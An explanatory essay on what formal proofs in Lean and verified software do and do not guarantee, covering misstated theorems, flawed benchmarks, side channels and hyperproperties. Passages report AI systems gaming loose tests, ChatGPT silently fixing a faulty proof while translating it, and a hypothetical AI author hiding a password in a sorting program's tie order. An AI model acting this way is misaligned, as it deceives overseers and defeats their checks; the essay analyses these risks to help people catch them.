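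A theorem can look right and mean something else. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the whole numbers and then appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Two of the misleading files that Sonny tested use redefinitions to prove "2 + 2 = 5". One uses a number system with only one number, so all numbers are equal, and the other redefines the plus sign to add an extra 1. The checkers correctly accepted both files, because each proof is valid under its file's definitions. Taking definitions only from Mathlib rules out such tricks.

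Machines can do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions, but the first needs a person. The user must supply comparator with the correct statement in a "challenge" file, according to the tool's entry on Reservoir, Lean's package directory. If the challenge is wrong, comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong statement.

### Trouble with zero

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks roughly like this:

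```lean
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement seems to mean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but it is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because compiling checks that it is well formed, not that it is true. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the problem.

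This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. For even numbers from 6 upwards, the conjecture says that each is the sum of two odd primes. For instance, 20 is 7 + 13. A statement like Karazoupis's can be written as follows:

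```lean
def FakeGoldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

In ordinary arithmetic, (p + q) − n = 0 means that p + q equals n. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The formula therefore requires only that p + q be no greater than n, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis submitted his proof to an online version of comparator, and all six kernel checks accepted it. He also tried the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

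Lean has several conventions of this kind, because a function in Lean must return some value for every input of the right type. Two divided by zero is 0, and the real square root function returns 0 for −1. Experts know these conventions and still have to watch for them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that gave Mathlib its statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every point where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Zeta is undefined at 1, so Lean's version has to be assigned a value there.

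According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean made no exception for 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if Lean's value for the zeta function at 1 were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement would be trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the problem did not arise. The official statement now excludes 1, and a Lean proof shows that the two versions are equivalent.

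### How often the theorem and the claim differ

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished at the time. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis also leaves out the main theorem.

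The 13% is a minimum, since nobody had yet checked many of the other results against all four questions. Buzzard had no reason to expect those results to fail.

A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one space has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. A reader who hears that the result "is checked in Lean" could easily assume that this stronger claim was checked too.

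In these cases the Lean theorem is correct but narrower than the one in the paper. Large-scale translation has produced more serious errors. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Several of the researchers had also worked on the single-textbook translation by Gloeckle and colleagues. Bastounis and his co-authors quote Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the AI had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib. These are forum comments about a few of the books, not a systematic audit, but they come from people who read the code.

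In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of problems that AI developers use to measure how well their systems prove theorems in Lean. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting copies and revised editions, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the computer certified the fault, for example by finding numbers that made the supposed theorem false. Because many of the problems are copies, these figures don't give an error rate. But AI developers had used these collections for years, and many had assumed that a machine-checked benchmark needed no further checking.

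Some of the faults made problems impossible to solve, and others made them trivial. In one collection, a problem about repeating patterns included a condition that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so an AI could prove the statement without doing any of the intended mathematics. In another collection, a problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the equality cases.

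### Statements thousands of lines long

Checking a statement against what we meant is manageable when the statement is short. *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all five theorems in Alpöge's release, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a wider family of functions. But those lines use terms such as `riemannZeta`, so a reader also has to trust their definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, those definitions are in Mathlib, which people have reviewed carefully.

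Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions needed to state many important theorems. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. That code only states the conjecture, and someone would have to read it to know what a proof had proved.

The classification of finite simple groups is a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no pattern. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification in Lean. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter to the statement's meaning. Most of the sporadic groups still have no definition in Mathlib. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked Axiom's definitions carefully.

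He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, because if the AI had garbled the definition of a sporadic group, that group would probably be missing from the catalogue, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is in the catalogue, it would still be true if the catalogue had a few extra entries or the definition of "simple" were too narrow. As with the translated CompCert theorems, a successful proof doesn't reveal mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

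### Is faithful translation impossible?

In autoformalisation, an AI translates ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. They argue separately that no AI can ever translate all mathematics faithfully.

Their first argument starts from a small experiment. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it corrected the error without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the proof compiled might conclude that the original was sound.

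We should expect this from the usual method, in which an AI revises its Lean code until the checker accepts it. If the written proof has a gap, the AI has to find a different argument. The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds on the effect of pressure.

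The researchers don't say that OpenAI's paper contains a mistake, and they accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct. The differences don't affect the answer to whether the equations can blow up, because Lean's theorem rests on Lean's own lemmas. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in new work would need to check the written argument herself or ask for a Lean proof of that exact lemma, since Lean hasn't checked it. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which proposes its own way of turning AI-written text into formal expressions and discusses the Navier–Stokes case as an example, also distinguishes matching statements from matching proofs and describes the second as much harder.

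The second argument is a theorem about ambiguity. Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial equation in n and some unknowns. She defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers (zero included), and r as 1/(N + 1). Then she remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for every number, but the remark assumes that N exists. If the equation is x + y − n = 0, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so N and r don't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

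An AI could easily translate it into Lean anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, `sInf`, returns 0 for the empty set. N would then be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept a theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

It's easy to see that N doesn't exist here, but no method works for every equation. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can decide that in every case. Deciding whether there is some n for which the equation has no solution is harder still, and even a machine that could answer every halting question would sometimes fail. The researchers make the problem as hard as they like by adding more conditions of the form "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N.

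They therefore conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". They define a "faithful" translator as one that always gives either a correct translation or a correct verdict that none exists. They define a "computational problem" as one that an algorithm can solve by taking some fixed, finite number of limits, one after another.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on everyday practice. It rules out a translator that never fails on any possible text, a standard no human mathematician meets either. A practical translator can return "I don't know" or ask the author. It can also require a Lean proof that N exists before using it. An author who defines "the smallest n such that…" should normally prove that such an n exists anyway, and the AI can then translate the proof along with the definition. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI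 systems mistranslate real texts, and Meta's textbooks are better evidence on this than the theorem.

### Specifications that AI writes for programs

Experts can look up the agreed meaning of a famous theorem, but a program's specification usually has to be written from a customer's description. AI systems now write many of these specifications too.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 164 small programming problems. Each model got a description of a problem and a correct program, and had to write a specification in Rocq. The specification then had to accept a set of correct outputs, about 756 per problem on average, and reject ten wrong ones produced by deliberately damaged versions of the program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 problems (28%), while DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on two.

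These scores probably make the specifications look worse than they were. A model had to prove in Rocq that a specification accepted an output, and it often couldn't. Even with specifications written by human experts, the best model could prove all the correct examples for only 50 of the 164 problems. Many specifications may therefore have failed only because the model couldn't find a proof. But the researchers accepted a model's judgment, without a proof, that a specification rejected a wrong output, so some weak specifications may have passed. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and current ones are much better at proofs.

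An earlier benchmark, CLEVER (2025), set a stricter standard by requiring the AI to prove its specification equivalent to one that people had written. Yang and colleagues report that even the best models had very low success rates, and that it was often unclear whether a failure came from the specification or the proof.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) avoids this difficulty by running the specifications instead of proving things about them. The researchers asked models to take correct programs and insert conditions that are checked as the program runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for conditions that held when the correct program ran, and only 0.26 for detecting damaged versions of the program. The model is old and small, so the numbers are out of date, but the pattern is still worth noting because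 a condition too weak to ever fail passes on a correct program just as a useful one does.

Two newer benchmarks test situations closer to real use. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the AI works from a user's request to write the specification, then the program, then the proof. A mistake in the specification changes what the program has to do and what the proof has to show, so the proof may succeed because of the mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives models both the requirements and a program that may be wrong. An AI that follows the program too closely will write the bug into the specification, and the proof will then certify the bug. Systems that derive specifications from existing code, as Syme's agents did for the drone autopilot, run this risk.

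### Checking a specification

The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on examples. The clinic's manager can do this without reading Lean if somebody shows her the arrivals Ana, Ben and Chloe with several possible outputs and tells her which ones `CorrectSort` accepts. If she objects to an accepted list that puts Chloe ahead of Ana, she has found the missing rule about ties. Karazoupis's fake Goldbach statement fails the same kind of test, because it accepts 3 and 3 as an answer for 20 even though they add up to 6.

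Software can do part of this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare their checkers to unit tests, the small tests programmers write for each piece of code. The checkers look for numbers that disprove a statement, conditions that can't all hold, and subtractions or divisions where nothing rules out problem cases such as dividing by zero. They take little effort to run and found hundreds of definite errors, but they also raise false alarms, and they can't check whether a sensible-looking statement is the intended one.

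Another approach is to look for wrong programs that the specification allows. The toolkit built by Fonseca and colleagues does this by deliberately damaging a verified program. The clinic's program, for example, still satisfies `CorrectSort` if we change `≤` to `<` in `place`. The manager then has to decide whether the change is harmless or the specification is too weak. This works well when the specification is weaker than the program, but it can't reveal a requirement that both leave out. If the clinic wants children to go first and neither the program nor the specification mentions age, a small change to the program is unlikely to reveal the omission.

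*The Twenty Lines* does something similar with the Riemann hypothesis, removing one condition at a time to see what goes wrong. Without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the statement is false, since zeta is zero at −2. This shows what the existing conditions are for, though a reader still has to ask whether any are missing.

Kleppmann and de Moura suggest translating the specification back into plain language, which helps people who can't read the formal version. If an AI describes `CorrectSort` as putting patients with the same grade "in any order", the manager will notice. But the AI might also describe `FakeGoldbach` as Goldbach's conjecture, because the formal statement looks like it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone then has to check the back-translation, which is the original problem in reverse. An AI that hasn't seen the original request would be a sensible choice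 of translator, because it can't simply repeat the request.

The evidence on how well AI judges translations is mixed. In Meta's textbook project, other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness, and they missed faults that Lean experts found quickly. But when Bastounis and his co-authors told GPT-6 Astra which passages of the Navier–Stokes proof they suspected, it described each mismatch in detail in a little over three minutes. AI therefore seems useful for finding mismatches, which people can then confirm, but its failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none.

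The most demanding method is to write the specification twice, independently, and have a machine prove the two versions equivalent. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) writes out the Riemann hypothesis in full, without using Mathlib's name for it, and Lean accepted a proof that derives this version from Alpöge's theorem. If two people specify the clinic's sort separately and only one of them thinks of ties, the equivalence proof will fail, and the failure will show them a list on which their specifications disagree.

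Two versions can still share a mistake. The restated Riemann hypothesis uses the same definition of `riemannZeta` as the original, so any error in that definition would affect both. Theorems that people have proved about the function guard against this. Loeffler and Stoll's project showed that it obeys the known equation relating its values at s and 1 − s, and Mathlib has a proof that it is zero at −2, −4 and so on. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass such tests. For programs, different people or different AI models should again write the two versions.

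Writing everything twice used to take too much work for most projects, and the equivalence proofs were too hard for AI. Both obstacles are shrinking as provers improve. For the classification of finite simple groups, a second team could define the 26 sporadic groups from the published literature, without looking at Axiom's definitions, and ask an AI to prove that the two sets of groups match. Somebody would still have to read one of the two sets of definitions, but could choose the clearer one.

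## What unwanted behaviour can a correctness proof leave open?

Suppose the clinic's manager has read the specification of her sorting program and agrees with every line. The program could still do things she doesn't want, because a theorem covers only what its formal model describes. `CorrectSort` relates the input list to the output list. It doesn't restrict how long the program runs, how much memory it uses or what data it leaves there.

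Researchers can add some of these effects to the model. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists proofs of limits on how much stack memory a program needs after compilation by CompCert, CakeML or Jasmin, another verified compiler. Such a limit would have ruled out the Verdi bug in which a function ran out of stack memory. Researchers have also verified an analysis for CompCert that gives a program's longest possible running time. But a program that stays within a time limit can still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run.

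### A correct PIN check that leaks the PIN

Suppose staff unlock the clinic's records with a four-digit PIN, and an AI writes the function that compares a guess with the real one. The specification requires the function to return "yes" exactly when the two are equal. The obvious program compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. It meets the specification, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the PIN one digit at a time, and needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

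This is a side channel, a route by which information leaks through something other than the program's stated output. The usual defence in cryptography is to write "constant-time" code. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) defines this using a leakage trace, which records every memory address the program reads or writes and which way it goes at every branch, but not the values read or written. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same leakage trace, whatever the secrets are. Despite the name, the running time can vary, but only with public information.

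In the PIN check, the guess is public and the PIN is secret. If the guess is 1234, the obvious program stops after one digit when the PIN is 5678 but after two when it is 1999, so the traces differ. A constant-time version always compares all four digits and gives its answer at the end. To prove that it is constant-time, one shows that the guess alone determines the trace:

> there is a function f such that, for every guess and every PIN, trace(guess, PIN) = f(guess)

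The order of the words matters, as Conoly and his co-authors explain with a similar example. If you could choose a different f for each PIN, f could have the PIN built into it, and even the leaky program would pass.

### How a compiler can bring the leak back

A compiler can detect that the answer must be "no" once a single digit differs, and add an instruction that jumps to the end of the function. This makes the program faster without changing its answer, but it brings back the timing leak. *Formalization of security* describes this as a well-known fault of mainstream compilers. CompCert's original theorem doesn't rule it out either, because running time isn't part of the behaviour that the theorem preserves. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has the same problem. Cryspen tries to prevent such leaks with careful coding practices, but it has no proof that the compiled program is free of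 them.

Compilers can also undo precautions about memory. A careful program overwrites the PIN with zeros after using it. Since the program never reads those zeros, the compiler may delete the overwriting step, which leaves the PIN in memory. *Information-Flow Preservation in Compiler Optimisations* (2019) identifies this optimisation, called dead-store elimination, as a source of leaks. It presents a method, tried out on CompCert, for detecting and closing them automatically.

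Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, proved that a slightly modified CompCert keeps constant-time programs constant-time. This did not follow directly from CompCert's existing proof, which compares one run of the source program with one run of the compiled program, whereas constant time concerns two runs of the same program with different secrets. They had to find and change the compiler passes that could introduce leaks. They also added support for conditional moves, instructions that choose between two values without a branch.

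Their proof assumes that the source program leaves no choices to the compiler. Real languages leave many, such as where in memory to put a temporary variable. Any address is allowed, but if a compiler picked one according to a secret, the address would reveal the secret. Conoly and colleagues extended the definition of constant time to specify which choices may depend on secrets. They then proved that a compiler for a C-like language preserves constant time under this definition, down to the machine code of a RISC-V processor.

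That proof removes the need to trust the compiler, but its users still have to trust the model of the processor, including its rules about what information each instruction leaks. Under those rules, an addition reveals nothing about the numbers being added. If a real chip took longer to add some numbers than others, the theorem would still be true of the model, but the chip would leak information about those numbers.

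### What Spectre changed

In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit instructions that the leakage trace leaves out. When a processor reaches a branch, it often guesses which way the program will go and starts running those instructions before it knows. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded instructions may already have changed the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A constant-time proof of the kind described above covers only instructions on the path the program actually takes, not those run after a wrong guess. Barthe and colleagues note this exception when they describe constant-time code as much harder to break.

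Spectre didn't refute any theorem about seL4, because none of them covers timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) says the verification "has no concept of time". According to seL4's list of assumptions, the secrecy proof covers only information that programs could pass through the operating-system kernel's stored data.

Spectre changed which programs people have to worry about. A Trojan is a program written to leak secrets, and before Spectre one might have hoped to keep Trojans out by running only software that wasn't malicious. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, point out that Spectre lets an attacker assemble a Trojan from fragments of innocent code. They conclude that nobody can realistically rule Trojans out, so the operating system has to stop them from passing information to anyone else.

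The standard way to get information out uses the cache. A spy program fills the cache with its own data and waits while the Trojan runs. The Trojan's data pushes some of the spy's data out. The spy then times each read as it goes through all its data again, and the slow reads show which parts of the cache the Trojan used. The two programs never share memory, so seL4's ordinary protection doesn't stop this.

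Under the proposed remedy, time protection, the operating system divides the large caches between programs. Whenever it switches programs, it resets everything it can't divide, such as the small caches inside the processor core. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, because how long the reset takes could itself reveal information.

Proving that this works is hard because nobody outside the chipmaker knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues track only the set of addresses that a program might access, so their theorem covers every possible sequence of accesses within that set. If each program's set stays within its own share of memory, and the switch between programs works as described, no secret reaches any part of the hardware that another program can observe.

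Attempting the proof helped the researchers find a flaw in an earlier version of time protection. That version tried to put part of the cache into a known state by reading certain data in a fixed order, which doesn't work on a processor whose rules for replacing cached data are unknown. They also measured one leak, which carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit under partial time protection, when two programs shared a copy of the operating-system kernel. Under full protection, when each program had its own copy, the leak carried 0.1 thousandths of a bit, no more than one would expect from sampling error.

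The theorem doesn't cover leaks through heat, sound or power consumption. It also assumes a single processor core, programs that aren't allowed to communicate at all, and hardware that can reset itself completely. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm chips his group's colleagues tested couldn't reset many of their internal components, which made some leaks impossible to close. An experimental RISC-V processor now has an instruction for resetting such components.

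The theorem also assumes that seL4 itself keeps each program's addresses within its share, which somebody still has to prove. The first attempt broke so many of seL4's existing proofs that the team changed its approach. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress, and the proof for the C code depends on it. For now, a clinic with ordinary computers can't get this guarantee.

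### Ten patients and 3,628,800 correct lists

Even within the model, a specification may allow many outputs. If ten patients have the same urgency grade, `CorrectSort` accepts them in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A choice among N possibilities can convey log<sub>2</sub> N bits of information, so the order of these ten patients can convey about 21.8 bits, enough to encode any six-digit number. With a hundred patients, twenty in each of five grades, the order could convey about 305 bits.

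Suppose the clinic adds each patient's diagnosis to the records but doesn't show it on the waiting-room screen. A sorting program could put patients with a certain diagnosis ahead of others with the same grade and still satisfy `CorrectSort`. Anyone who knew the program did this could learn about the patients' health from the screen. The program could also be unfair, for example by always putting people with certain surnames last within their grade.

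Requiring ties to stay in order of arrival prevents all of this. One way to write the stricter specification is:

```lean
def StableSort (sort : List Record → List Record) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Record,
    List.Pairwise (fun a b : Record => a.key ≤ b.key) (sort xs) ∧
    ∀ k : Nat, (sort xs).filter (fun r => r.key == k) =
      xs.filter (fun r => r.key == k)
```

The last two lines mean that, for every grade k, the output contains the same patients with that grade as the input, in the same order. The definition no longer needs a separate condition about rearrangement, because every record has a grade and so none can disappear. Each input has only one correct output, so the order of the list can't carry a hidden message (log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits).

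Specifications this tight are easy to write when there is only one right answer, as in arithmetic or computing a patient's bill. De Moura's proposal to use a slow, simple program as the specification also fixes a single right answer. But lean-zip's main theorem guarantees only that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The same data has many valid compressed forms, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the compressor produces.

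The developers could remove that choice by requiring the compressor to produce the same bytes as a simple reference compressor. But then nobody could introduce a better compression method without changing the specification. Conoly and his co-authors consider this kind of freedom a key requirement because it lets programmers improve a system later. The seL4 team removed every observable choice from its specification for the secrecy proof. Buckley and colleagues couldn't do the same for memory accesses, because chipmakers deliberately leave the order of those accesses open.

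Other tasks by nature have many acceptable answers. If an AI writes a program that draws up the clinic's staff rota, thousands of rotas may satisfy the rules on shifts and holidays. The manager could require the one that comes first in some fixed ordering, but finding that one may take far more computing than finding any acceptable rota. Tight specifications therefore seem practical for many small components, such as a sort, but much less practical for whole applications.

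### Properties that need more than one run

When a specification has to leave some freedom, it can still restrict what influences the choice. The clinic might accept any order for ties that doesn't depend on the diagnoses. A single list can't show whether the program follows this rule. If Chloe comes before Ana, the program could have used Chloe's diagnosis or just sorted ties in reverse alphabetical order. To find out, one has to change Chloe's diagnosis, keep everything else the same and compare the two lists.

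*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named such rules hyperproperties. In the paper, a trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. `CorrectSort` is an ordinary property, because one can judge each run by itself. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so one has to judge all of a system's possible runs together. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrecy. For example, "the average response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

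The main example is noninterference, which means that what people with access to secrets do has no effect on what people without access can observe. For the clinic's sort, a version of it is:

> for all lists xs and ys, if public(xs) = public(ys), then public(sort(xs)) = public(sort(ys))

Here "public" removes only the diagnoses. The condition allows a program to order ties by arrival or name, but not by diagnosis. Constant time applies the same idea and treats the leakage trace as an extra public output.

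A proof assistant can check a theorem like this as easily as any other. Clarkson and Schneider also show how to turn many hyperproperties into ordinary properties, which existing methods can handle. The technique is to run two copies of the program side by side and treat them as one system. The condition "if the public inputs match, the public outputs match" then describes each run of the combined system.

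Noninterference is often too strict. Even a constant-time PIN check has to reveal whether the guess was right, which depends on the secret PIN. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) mentions looser policies that allow a system to release chosen information or leak at a limited rate. Somebody then has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, because a proof can't settle that.

### Correct refinements that give away secrets

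One might expect any refinement of a secure specification to be secure too, but it may not be. Clarkson and Schneider give a small example. A system holds a secret bit, h, and its specification allows it to output 0, 1 or h. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Compare the specification with a program that always outputs h:

| | Possible outputs if h is 0 | Possible outputs if h is 1 |
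|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Program | 0 | 1 |

The specification follows the policy because both of its entries are the same. The program is a correct refinement because it does only what the specification allows, yet it reveals the secret every time. Buckley and colleagues give a more familiar example, a random-number generator specified only to return an integer. A program that returns somebody's secret number meets that specification.

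This can also happen by accident in real algorithms. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program in which several threads, or parts that run at the same time, share a stack of data. The program does not leak its secret variable if each stack operation happens in a single instant. The paper then replaces this idealised stack with a published one that several threads can use at once. The new stack is a correct refinement, but the program no longer satisfies noninterference, because the order in which the threads run can now make a public variable reveal the secret one.

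Clarkson and Schneider worked out that the hyperproperties that survive refinement are those that still hold when any of a system's possible runs are removed. The clinic's rule about diagnoses is one of them, because it must hold for every pair of runs, and removing runs doesn't create new pairs. The policy in the table isn't, because it requires certain other runs to be possible, and a refinement may remove them. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) instead defines a stronger kind of refinement that must also preserve the secrecy conditions.

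A proof that a specification keeps secrets and a proof that a program meets that specification therefore don't together show that the program keeps secrets. An overseer needs a secrecy property that survives refinement, a proof that each refinement step preserves secrecy, or a separate secrecy proof for the final program.

### If the author might be hostile

A proof works equally well against careless and hostile authors. If Lean has accepted a proof that the clinic's program satisfies `StableSort`, no author can hide a message in the order of the list. But the author's intent matters a great deal where a theorem leaves behaviour open. If the order of ties isn't specified, a careless programmer might settle them in some arbitrary way that tells nobody anything useful, while a saboteur would look for such a gap and use it to hide a message.

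Noninterference protects secrets that the program receives as input, but not secrets that its author already knew. Suppose an AI saw the clinic's database password while writing the sorting program and encoded it in the rule for ties. The order would not depend on the diagnoses, so the program would satisfy noninterference, but anyone who knew the encoding could still read the password from the list. `StableSort` rules this out because it allows only one order for each input list.

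AI systems have already exploited gaps in loose requirements, apparently without intending harm, as with the database that no longer stored its data and the C compiler with fixed values for its tests. Both cases involved tests, not proofs. A person rather than an AI designed the insecure examples that Kobeissi put through Hax, but they show that an author who knows what a proof covers can put a flaw outside that coverage.

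For a short program with a loose specification, reading the code is often better than relying on a proof. A reader would question why a sorting function looks up a patient's diagnosis, which a proof of `CorrectSort` wouldn't reveal. But reading the source doesn't reveal a leak that the compiler adds later, and before 2018 hardly any reader would have noticed code that was vulnerable to Spectre. Developers also often missed an easily spotted vulnerability that experimenters had planted, and a saboteur would choose something harder to spot. In a program of 100,000 lines, most readers would never reach the suspicious function.

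Limiting what the program can access is more reliable than reading it. The clinic could give the sorting program only each patient's grade and a number for order of arrival, and let a separate, very short program put the names back afterwards. The sorting program then can't leak diagnoses through any channel, including timing, because it never receives them. This applies, on a small scale, Buckley and colleagues' advice to assume that the program may be a Trojan and isolate it.

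Secrets that an author built into the sorting program could still leak through the order in which it lists patients with the same grade. The short program can prevent this by going through each finished list once and rejecting it if two such patients are out of order. Anyone who can program could read that check in a minute, however long and obscure the sorting program is. A rota has no such simple check, so the clinic would have to rely on keeping secrets away from the program and from the AI that writes it.

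## What is missing when a proof is correct but nobody can follow it?

Most of the worries about verified software don't apply to a famous theorem once several checkers have accepted its proof. A theorem can't leak a password or take too long to run, and experts usually agree on the wording of a famous one long before anyone proves it. But there may still be nobody who knows why the theorem is true. The clearest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude.

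### Certified in a day

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files and a four-page sketch of the argument. Experts couldn't make sense of the sketch. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, one of them thought it read as if an insane person had written it, and took the claim seriously only because of the Lean code.

Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics himself. He said he was releasing only the code because a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted he had inflated the number as a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

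On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof against Kevin Buzzard's four questions. On the first, whether the formal statement is the right one, they vouched only for the statement of the original Riemann hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib. Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The three statements about these functions come from the release itself. According to Artificial Wasteland, two of them would have been false with ≤ in place of <, because they would not have excluded genuine zeros whose real part is 0. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains why the wording is right in a piece he links to in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

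Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Sutherland, at MIT, had compiled all of it by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Everyone else who reported a successful build got the same export file, which is a plain-data copy of the proof. The later checks used this file.

The third question is whether the code proves the intended statement. Sutherland compared the two statements by machine and confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition.

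The fourth question is whether the proof is valid. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche did so in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the one that came with Lean didn't support one of the proof's type definitions and returned no verdict. Lean's official kernel was still running that evening, but it had accepted the proof by the time the Lean and Mathlib communities published their statement.

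On the day of Alpöge's release, another proof of the same hypothesis appeared. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, in 940 pages of ordinary mathematics, and an expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, people using AI models had found problems in it. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the group found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo's proof was wrong, but unlike Alpöge's correct proof, people could read it and find out exactly where it failed.

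### What people have learned from the proof

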